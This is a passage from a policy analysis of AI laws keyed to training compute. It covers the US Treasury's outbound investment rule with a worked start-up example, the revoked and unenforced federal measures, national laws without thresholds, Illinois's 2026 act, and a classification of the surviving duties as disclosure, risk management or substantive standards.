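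The exception for publicly traded securities is probably the most important. An American can buy ordinary shares in a listed Chinese company no matter how much compute its models used. Other exceptions cover mutual and index funds registered in the US, most derivatives, and shares that employees receive as pay. A passive investor in a private fund is exempt for commitments of up to $2 million, or for any amount if the fund agrees by contract not to use the money for covered deals. The exceptions for securities and funds do not apply if the investor gains more than the standard rights of a minority shareholder, such as a seat on the Chinese company's board.

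The Treasury can also exempt a particular deal that it considers to be in the national interest.

### Compute thresholds and other triggers

An AI company can come under the rule because of the compute used to train its system or because of the system's purpose. Either is enough, unlike in South Korea, where a system must meet every condition.

| Consequence for the investor | Training compute | Purpose, whatever the compute |
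|---|---|---|
| Investment prohibited | Above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | Designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use |
| Investment allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury | Above 10^23 operations | Designed for one of those uses, though not exclusively; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |

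Biological sequence data are records such as the order of the building blocks in DNA or a protein. The ban covers a general chatbot that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, even if nobody intends it for military use. It also covers a tiny model built only to aim missiles.

A deal that would otherwise only require notification can be prohibited if the company is on a government blacklist. These blacklists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

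The thresholds apply to a company that "develops" an AI system. Under the rule, developing includes design, testing and substantive changes to another company's model, such as removing its safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If a Chinese company made substantive changes to it and sold the result, the natural reading is that the company would be developing a system above the 10^25 threshold, even if its changes took very little compute. In the EU, the same company would usually have a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original compute.

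The US rule makes an exception for companies that adapt someone else's model only for their own internal, non-commercial use. The exception does not cover military, intelligence or surveillance uses, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.

### A start-up at 3 × 10^24 operations

Suppose an American venture capital fund wants to pay $20 million for a stake and a board seat in a private start-up in Hangzhou. The start-up has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 7.1 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, the training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the notification threshold and below the threshold for the general ban.

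The fund still has to find out what kind of data the start-up used. If most of it was biological sequences, the lower threshold of 10^24 applies and the fund can't invest. It also has to ask what the model is for, who uses it and whether the start-up is on a blacklist. If none of the answers triggers the ban, the fund can go ahead.

The fund can complete the deal before telling the Treasury, because notice isn't due until 30 calendar days after completion. The Treasury doesn't review deals case by case, and the fund should expect no reply beyond an acknowledgement of receipt.

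The notification has to include:

- the value of the deal, the reasons for it, and the fund's shares and board seats afterwards;
- the start-up's owners, directors and managers;
- the activity that brings the start-up under the rule, and the known uses and users of its products.

The fund's chief executive, or another authorised officer, must certify that the information is accurate and complete to the best of the fund's knowledge. A deliberately false certification is a crime. The fund must keep the notification and its supporting documents, including the start-up's pitch deck, for ten years.

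An investor in a chip company has to state how advanced the company's manufacturing process is. There is no matching item for the number of operations used to train a model, although the description of an AI start-up's activity would presumably include that number.

The answer changes if the start-up keeps training. It needs another 7 × 10^24 operations to reach 10^25, which would take about 20 days on 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 40% utilisation. Negotiations could easily last longer than that, so a deal that was notifiable when they began could be illegal by the time it closes.

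| Situation | Position of the fund |
|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 before the deal is complete | It can't invest |
| The model passes 10^25 afterwards, and nobody had planned this at the time | It can keep its stake but can't buy more shares from the start-up |
| The fund made a loan convertible into shares, and the model passes 10^25 before conversion | It can't convert the loan, because conversion is a separate transaction |

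The hardest case is a start-up that has used 3 × 10^24 operations and is raising money to go past 10^25. Developing a system includes designing it, so the start-up may already be developing a system in the prohibited category. But the threshold refers to a system "that is trained" with more than 10^25 operations, and the start-up's system has not yet reached that level. A cautious fund would probably treat the investment as prohibited, or make the start-up promise to stay below the threshold.

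### What the investor should have known

The rule generally applies only if the investor knows that it is dealing with a covered foreign person. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case, or having "reason to know" it, so an investor can't avoid the rule by not asking. The Treasury considers what the investor could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", including what questions it asked, what contractual assurances it sought, what public and private information it checked, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

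Investors objected that much of this information is available only from the Chinese company, which may consider it secret. They asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee that the US Treasury would not penalise anyone who relied on the company's answers in good faith. The Treasury refused, but added a clause requiring it to consider all the circumstances. It also suggested that investors obtain contractual assurances where facts are hard to establish and there are no warning signs.

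The compute figure is even harder to check than in the other regimes, because it comes from a start-up that wants the investment and has no duty to report the figure to the Treasury. A competent investor can at least check it against the number of parameters and tokens, or against the start-up's chips.

If the fund later learns that the real total was 1.2 × 10^25, it has 30 days to correct its notification. Its honest mistake may not be a complete defence, because the definition of a prohibited transaction has no separate knowledge test for the 10^25 threshold. The fund knew the model was above 10^23, so it knew the start-up was a covered foreign person. The Treasury might still treat a careful investor leniently.

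An American can't avoid the ban by investing through a foreign company. A US parent must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making prohibited investments. An American partner in an independent foreign fund can't approve such an investment either, but may withdraw from the decision, negotiations and paperwork and let colleagues proceed.

When the rule was issued, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher. For the $20 million investment, the maximum is $40 million, nearly 2,000 times South Korea's maximum fine. A wilful violation can also lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell the stake.

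### Why the Treasury chose these numbers

In June 2024, the Treasury proposed 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 as the threshold for the general ban. Several commenters preferred 10^26, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI. The Treasury chose 10^25 after considering how many models were above each level and where they came from. It concluded that its final thresholds would cover a number of Chinese models with implications for national security.

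Later data support that reasoning. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu among the developers with models above 10^25, but the only models it places above 10^26 are from xAI and Anthropic. With a threshold of 10^26, the ban's compute test might not have covered any known Chinese model by the end of 2025.

The alternatives for notifications were 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, and no commenter expressed a preference. The Treasury chose 10^23, again by looking at which publicly known Chinese models that threshold would cover. It wanted information about investments in less advanced models too, partly to help it decide on future rules.

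One commenter asked the Treasury to require only notification of investments in biological models, arguing that the evidence linking training compute to biological risk was inconclusive. The Treasury kept the ban and set the threshold at 10^24 operations.

The Treasury fitted these figures to the Chinese models that existed in 2024, and none of them marks a level at which a model becomes dangerous. This suits a rule about competition with one country, but it also means the figures go out of date quickly. The rule requires the Treasury to reassess them periodically, and the department expected to have to change them.

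It also considered covering the whole AI sector without thresholds, but rejected that option because the economic cost would have been "significantly greater" and the rule would have covered civilian products with no bearing on national security.

### About 100 notifications in 21 months

Investors sent the US Treasury about 100 notifications in roughly the programme's first 21 months, according to the department's proposal for new rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That total covers both semiconductors and AI, and some of the AI notifications may have been due to a system's purpose rather than its training compute, so the number due to compute could be very small.

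The Treasury had expected far more notifications. In 2024 it estimated 318 a year, or about 560 over 21 months. That figure included a large allowance for missing data. The department had started with about 106 deals a year, doubled the number, and then raised the result by half after receiving comments. Even 106 a year would have meant about 185 notifications over the period, nearly twice the actual total.

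Part of the difference may be deals that the ban stopped, since investors don't notify the Treasury of deals they never make. Other investors may have avoided Chinese technology altogether. Some may have invested without filing, and the Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that might have been prohibited or gone unreported. The low total could mean either that the rule deters investors or that they ignore it.

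### The COINS Act

The programme originally depended on a national emergency that President Biden had declared, so a later president could have ended it without Congress. One commenter in 2024 also questioned whether the Treasury had authority to run it. Congress largely settled both matters on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill.

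The Act requires the Treasury to regulate outbound investment and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original three sectors, according to the department's press release *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It also extends the programme beyond China to countries including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Act leaves the technical details to the Treasury, so the statute does not include the compute thresholds.

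Nothing changed for investors at the end of 2025. According to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the Act gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. Part 850 remains in effect until the Treasury issues them.

### The proposal to ban investment in any "super intelligence system"

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed prohibiting American investment in covered foreign persons that develop any "super intelligence system". Wiseman and Tang (2026) explain in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that this is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the ban would not be limited to extraordinarily powerful AI. It would replace the present system of notifications and bans based on purpose and training compute, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound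 Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

The compute thresholds would therefore disappear for new investments. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the speed of AI progress, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single benchmark. In Rhodium's reading, the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

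The start-up in Hangzhou would be off limits whether it used 10^20 operations or 3 × 10^24. The fund would only need to establish that the start-up was Chinese and developed AI, and would no longer have to estimate its compute. That removes the problem of unverifiable figures, but it is much the same sector-wide approach that the Treasury rejected as too costly in 2024. Investments of $50,000 or less would remain exempt, as would many financial investments, including stock purchases.

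The proposal also addresses companies that move abroad. Rhodium reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposed rules would cover companies under Chinese "control or direction", even if Chinese owners hold less than half the shares.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the proposal. He told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". Jason Chipman, a lawyer at WilmerHale, said investors would need more substantial compliance programmes.

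The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The final rule could still restore some thresholds. Either way, Part 850 will continue to govern earlier deals, so the Treasury could apply the 10^25 threshold to an investment made in 2025.

### Whether an investor's duty belongs in the tally

The argument for leaving the rule out is that it does not regulate AI development. A Chinese company can train a model with 10^27 operations, skip every safety test and release it to the public without violating Part 850. If the company has no American investors, the rule may not affect it at all. Commenters in 2024 also warned that investors from other countries could replace the Americans, in which case the rule would change the company's shareholders but not its model.

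A specific model's training compute determines whether an investor has a legal duty, and the penalties for ignoring that duty are severe. The threshold also gives a start-up that needs American money a reason to stay below 10^25 and to keep records that prove it. Few duties in the other four regimes are as definite as this ban, which an investor can't satisfy by writing a policy or publishing a report.

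The Treasury's rule imposes legal duties triggered by training compute, but not on AI developers. If the rule is excluded, only the EU's regime applied on 31 December 2025, and that regime was not fully enforceable.

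## Triggers that lapsed, and laws that never had one

Four other federal measures in the United States tied legal consequences to training compute. By the end of 2025, President Trump had revoked one of them, and two had only been proposed. The fourth, the AI Diffusion Rule, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although the Commerce Department had announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

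| Measure | Compute trigger | Consequence | Information or conduct | Status on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 using mainly biological sequence data | Developer reports to the Commerce Department | Information | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce's reporting rule | Above 10^26 | Developer reports every quarter | Information | Proposed in September 2024, not final |
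| Commerce's cloud rule | Above 10^26, on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second (the order's interim test) | Cloud company reports foreign customers' training runs | Information, backed by a ban on supplying resellers that don't report | Proposed in January 2024, not final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 or more, closed weights only | Developer needs a licence to send the weights abroad | Conduct | In the regulations, not enforced |

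### The reports that President Biden ordered

Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in actual use, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general model that could also threaten security. Commerce was to write its own technical definition of these models, and the order's compute figures applied until it did. The figure for biological models, 10^23, was a tenth of the level at which the Treasury later banned investment in such models.

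Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting requirement did not make developers run these tests or stop them from releasing a model with alarming results.

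The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained a large model on it.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to file their reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and it still had not done so by the end of 2025.

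### Reports from cloud companies

The same order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. The rule would require them to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the order's interim test, a model met that description if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster, in a single data centre, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

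A cluster of 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 runs at exactly that speed. A foreign customer that split the same training run between two data centres with 50,000 chips each would apparently have escaped the test, even though the total number of operations was the same.

Foreign resellers were another way around the rule, because they could rent American computing power and pass it on. The order therefore called for cloud companies to cut off any foreign reseller that didn't report its own customers' training runs. This would have restricted business dealings only to make the reports complete.

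Commerce proposed the rule on reporting AI training in January 2024, together with a requirement to verify foreign customers' identities. Revoking President Biden's order removed the instruction to collect the reports, but the identity checks still had a basis in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. Neither requirement was final by the end of 2025.

### A licence for model weights

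The Diffusion Rule restricted what a company could do with a model it had already trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published the rule a few days before President Biden left office (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Most of it concerned the export of AI chips, but it also added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers have not published the weights.

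A company needed a licence to export such weights to any country if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, unless an exception applied, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The control also applied to foreign developers, so it would have covered the weights if a French company had trained such a model in a data centre full of American chips.

The control on model weights had broad exceptions. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country could store its weights in most of the world without a licence if the facility met strict security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that, even above 10^26 operations, the control did not cover published weights or closed models less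 powerful than the best published ones.

Suppose an American company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it was better than any published model.

| What the company wanted to do with the weights | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Store them in its own data centre in India | No, if the facility met the security conditions |
| Give them to an Indian company | Yes |
| Store them in China | Yes |
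| Publish them for anyone to download, in China or elsewhere | No |

The last row shows the rule's oddest feature. A company could publish its model's weights for anyone to download without a licence, but it needed one to share unpublished weights with a single firm in Mumbai. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so whenever somebody published a better open model, every closed model weaker than the new one became exempt.

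The security conditions were far more specific than those in the surviving regimes. A company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and monitor how much information left through every interface. If the weights could leak through an interface within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, well-defined one, such as a service that answers questions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is some 25 pages of plain text every second and far less than a popular chatbot sends out.

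Data-centre operators abroad could apply for a general authorisation to receive American chips. Authorised operators needed permission to train a model covered by the rule anywhere outside the United States and the listed allies. They could fine-tune one without permission if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. The European Commission's threshold for modifiers is a third.

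### Announced in May 2025, removed in November 2026

Companies were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and said it had told its staff not to enforce it. An agency can't repeal a regulation by press release, so the announcement did not end the rule, although many accounts treat it as having done so.

Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF of the same release it wrote that it had "initiated" one. Asked to explain, the department replied in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was legally in effect until Commerce completed that process.

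GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was a rule too, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. In GAO's view, a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation goes further than setting priorities, because it removes the obligations of everyone the regulation covers.

Commerce had tried to finish rescinding the Diffusion Rule before GAO ruled. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In August, the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still contained one of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

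The formal removal came on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the department had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights was removed, although a few of the rule's chip provisions remain.

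A strictly legal count for 31 December 2025 therefore comes to six regimes rather than five. Formally, a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence that day was violating export law and could have faced a penalty because of its own model's training compute. In 2026, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

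But a count of the rules companies had to take into account should leave out the Diffusion Rule. GAO acknowledged that the rule's rights and obligations "no longer function in practice". Commerce had the power to enforce it but had publicly promised not to. The EU's rules were in a different position at the time, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce them but was preparing to.

### National laws without a compute trigger

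Several other countries had passed AI laws by the end of 2025, and under most of them, who is regulated depends on how people use a system or who can access it.

| Place | Law or proposal | Status on 31 December 2025 | Compute trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, and earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media | In force | None known | Duties depend on offering a service to the public and on its power to sway opinion |
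| Japan | AI Promotion Act | In force | None known | Companies must cooperate with government policy; the Act has no penalties |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Passed; applicable from March 2026 | None known | Sorts systems into three levels of risk |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence | Signed; applicable from January 2026 | None known | Sorts systems by risk and autonomy |
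| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Passed in December; not yet promulgated | None known | Sets principles and leaves risk categories to ministries |
| Italy | Law 132/2025 | In force | None of its own | Adds no duties for general-purpose models to those in the EU's AI Act |
| United Kingdom | No government bill on frontier AI | Pending as a policy only | None in law | Ansari classes the British approach as "non-statutory" |
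| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate; pending in the Chamber of Deputies | None known | Regulates mainly by the risk of each use |

"None known" is less certain than a number in a statute. It is based on how each law selects the companies it covers, and a threshold could still appear in a decree or a technical standard. South Korea's Act contains no figure either; the 10^26 threshold is in the presidential decree. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan also leave much of the detail to later rules, so any of them could add a compute threshold without passing another law.

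Vietnam is the least certain entry, because it is unclear whether any draft of its law included a compute threshold that legislators later dropped. Early drafts closely followed the EU's AI Act, whose category for the most powerful models depends on training compute.

China matters most, because its companies train the largest models outside the United States. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, list the main Chinese instruments, among them rules on recommendation algorithms, on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated images, voices and video) and on generative AI services. The generative AI rules cover a public chatbot whether its training took 10^22 operations or 10^26. A model that a company keeps internal can fall outside all of these instruments, whatever its size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reported that Chinese policy circles had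 discussed compute thresholds, but no Chinese law had adopted one by the end of 2025.

Italy has no threshold of its own, but the EU's applies there directly. A list of countries where a threshold applies would therefore include all 27 EU members, but a list of laws would include the EU's only once.

British ministers had promised legislation for the most powerful models since 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, so a British developer that passed 10^26 operations had no obligations to its own government as a result. Ansari nonetheless lists the United Kingdom beside the EU and the revoked American order in a table of existing threshold regimes, describing its benchmarks as comparable but less prescriptive and giving no number.

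### What 2026 added

Federal policy in 2026 turned to measures other than training compute. The November export rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its threshold is a combined chip performance equal to about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations, but the rule applies from the first day because its threshold is based on hardware speed, not the size of any training run. Executive Order 14409 identifies "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarking of their capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

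The main new compute trigger came from Illinois, where Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California and New York. An earlier version of the bill also matched California's casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk (Illinois General Assembly).

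With Illinois added and the Diffusion Rule removed, six regimes had training-compute triggers in early December 2026. The triggers in the EU, California, South Korea and the US Treasury's rules already applied, and those in New York and Illinois were due to apply from 1 January 2027. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover almost the same developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency.

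Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April to hire an auditor.

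Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

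Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Greenberg Traurig writes that it covers substantial compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper, quoting the statute, limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor would not have to check whether a developer had reported its incidents. Incident reporting is the part of the Californian law that has had the most problems.

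Either way, an audit would fill one of California's gaps. It might catch Alder, the imaginary developer that skipped the outside testing it had promised. Birch, whose framework promised very little, would probably still pass.

The first audits may also take a while to produce results. The Illinois law's duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028 as well, so an auditor hired that day would have no earlier year of compliance with the law to examine. The large developers will by then have had frameworks in California for two years, but the Illinois audit doesn't cover their compliance with California law.

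## Are the surviving duties transparency rules or safety standards?

On 31 December 2025, the five regimes contained 21 main duties that depended on training compute. A narrow majority, 11, were duties to publish information or give it to an authority. Seven were risk-management duties, and three were substantive standards.

| Regime | Disclosure | Notification | Risk management | Substantive standard | Changes in 2026 |
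|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None | Tell the Commission about a model above 10^25; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; ensure adequate cybersecurity | None | Same duties, now enforceable |
| California | Publish a framework; publish a report at release | Report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Follow the framework | None | Duties began on 1 January |
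| New York, as signed | Publish a safety protocol | Send the protocol to the state; report safety incidents | Write and implement the protocol | Have safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk; don't deploy a model that creates one | Both standards deleted; duties now close to California's, plus registration |
| South Korea | None | Submit results to the ministry | Manage risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to incidents | None | Duties began on 22 January, with incident reports added |
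| US investment rule | None | Investor notifies the Treasury of a deal | None | Investor may not make a prohibited deal | Same duties; replacement proposed |

The matrix leaves out duties that apply regardless of training compute, such as the EU's copyright rules for general-purpose models. It also leaves out the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and rules that only support other duties, such as those on record-keeping, misleading statements and whistleblowers. Read literally, a ban on punishing whistleblowers is a substantive standard because it forbids an act, but it does not set how safe a model must be.

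### How the count changes the answer

| What the count includes | Disclosure | Notification | Risk management | Substantive | Disclosure and notification together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five regimes, 31 December 2025 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 11 of 21 |
| The four that bind developers | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 of 19 |
| The two already applicable (EU and US) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 7 |
| The same five regimes, December 2026 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 14 of 22 |

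Disclosure and notification duties are a majority only in California, where they are four of the five duties. They are half of the duties in New York and in the US rule, and a minority in the EU and South Korea. In the two regimes that already applied at the end of 2025, no compute threshold required anyone to publish anything. The term "transparency rules" mostly fits the American state laws, which did not yet apply.

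The claim became more accurate in 2026, mainly because New York replaced its two substantive standards with more reporting.

The majority of 11 in 21 would disappear if South Korea's requirement that developers submit their risk management results to the ministry counted as part of managing risk. The count also depends on how the laws are divided into duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations in California, one more than the matrix. A simple count also gives a two-page summary the same weight as the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks, which could take hundreds of people.

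Risk management is more prominent when the rules are compared by content. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found four measures in all nine: a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and publication of the framework. Of these, only publication is a disclosure duty.

### Duties that are hard to classify

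The EU and South Korea require developers to reduce risks without stating how low the risks must be. This is arguably a safety standard, because the duty binds a company whatever its own policy says. An EU provider that found a grave risk and did nothing would clearly be in breach. Courts have worked out what equally vague terms require, such as "reasonable care" in accident law, case by case. The European Commission could do the same by deciding that a particular company's safeguards were not good enough.

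It had published no such decision by early December 2026. Until it does, two companies can accept very different levels of risk and both fairly argue that they comply. The law firm Freshfields calls the EU's approach "highly prescriptive", which describes the documents a company must prepare better than the safety it must achieve. The EU's duty is to manage risk for now, but it could become a safety standard without any change to the Act. That is less likely in South Korea, where the rules mostly describe a procedure and an order would most naturally require a company to complete a missing step.

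The EU's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is closer to a safety standard because outsiders can test it. A company can hire experts to try to steal a model's weights, but nobody can safely cause a catastrophe to test the safeguards against it. The Code of Practice also describes the kind of attacker to defend against. If the Commission treated that description as the minimum for every provider, "adequate" would have a fairly definite meaning. But the Code binds only the companies that signed it, and the Act doesn't specify an attacker.

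California's requirement that a developer follow its own framework can produce a hard limit. If a company promises never to release a model that passes a certain test for bioweapons knowledge, the state can penalise it if it releases one. But the company chose the test and can change it, so the requirement is risk management under the definition used here, even though it may sometimes have the effect of a standard.

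New York's ban on deploying dangerous models was a substantive standard in a signed law, so it belongs in a count for 31 December 2025. Leaving it out is also reasonable, since Governor Hochul had signed the law on condition that the legislature would remove the ban. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) already describes the replacement, calling the RAISE Act "nearly identical" to SB 53 and giving its maximum penalty for repeat violations as $3 million, the figure in the amended text. Without New York's two standards, disclosure and notification account for 11 of 19 duties.

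The only other substantive standard is the US ban on certain investments. It is not a safety standard, because it doesn't limit what the Chinese developer may release. With the New York provisions also gone, none of the five regimes now has a compute-triggered rule that sets how safe a developer's model must be.

### Whether the thresholds were stricter before 2025

Saying that compute thresholds "survived" as transparency duties is accurate for some proposals, which began as something stricter, but hardly for the laws that took effect.

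President Biden's 2023 executive order used its compute threshold to collect information. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, write that the order "never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms". It relied on reporting rules that the Commerce Department was to write. The department proposed two, but neither became final.

The strict measures were SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule. SB 1047 included outside audits, a shutdown requirement, safety procedures before training, and penalties based on the cost of computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but it never became law. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule restricted what developers could do with their model weights, but the Commerce Department never enforced it.

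The surviving laws require more of developers than the 2023 US executive order, now revoked, which required only reports. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to mitigate risks, California's 2025 law requires them to follow their published frameworks, and Illinois's 2026 law adds audits. New York, by contrast, enacted a safety standard and then deleted it.

CSIS's account of the American states fits this history, in that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown requirement. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the five regimes requires one before release. Legislators mostly rejected strict rules before they could take effect, so there were few for later laws to weaken.

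### Regulation by planning

Risk-management duties are much older than AI law. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A rule can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. It can also require the company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and perhaps carry it out, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

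They argue that planning rules are most useful where regulators can't easily measure results and where companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technology to suit them all. For example, a meat inspector can't see bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the factory. American regulators therefore require food companies to find the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits for each and record whether they meet them.

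Frontier AI fits the condition about measurement well, because the disasters to be prevented are rare and tests of dangerous abilities are still poor. It fits the other condition less well, because only a dozen or so developers have trained models above the EU threshold and they use broadly similar methods, although those methods change fast. Coglianese and Crum put more weight on the variety of AI's uses and harms, which makes it hard for a regulator to write fixed rules in advance. They compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road and management rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but only works if someone holds the other end.

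The small number of developers also weakens one argument against prior approval, that regulators lack the resources for it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources to review them, does not. One US chemical-accident rule covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for regulators to approve every plan. Reviewing a dozen AI frameworks would take much less work, though regulators would still need people who could tell a good one from a bad one.

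Planning rules can also work alongside fixed limits. The US Department of Agriculture combines its planning rules for meat with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Coglianese and Crum accept similar combinations for AI where a risk is well understood. They suggest that a regulator could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. None of the five regimes now combines a framework with a fixed limit of this kind for developers.

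### Evidence that planning rules work

The best evidence is from pollution control. Fourteen American states passed laws in the 1990s that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, about 31,000 in total. Plants covered by the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

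Massachusetts did this with a weak law. Factories had to write plans but did not have to follow them, and the plans were secret. In a survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. While planning, they had found changes that were worth making even though the law did not require them.

The results for food are encouraging but harder to interpret. After the new rules began, *Salmonella* in American meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, although other causes may have contributed. Compliance was poor over the same period. Inspectors who reviewed 47 meat plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, usually because the plant had not analysed its hazards fully. Planning rules may therefore do some good even when companies follow them badly.

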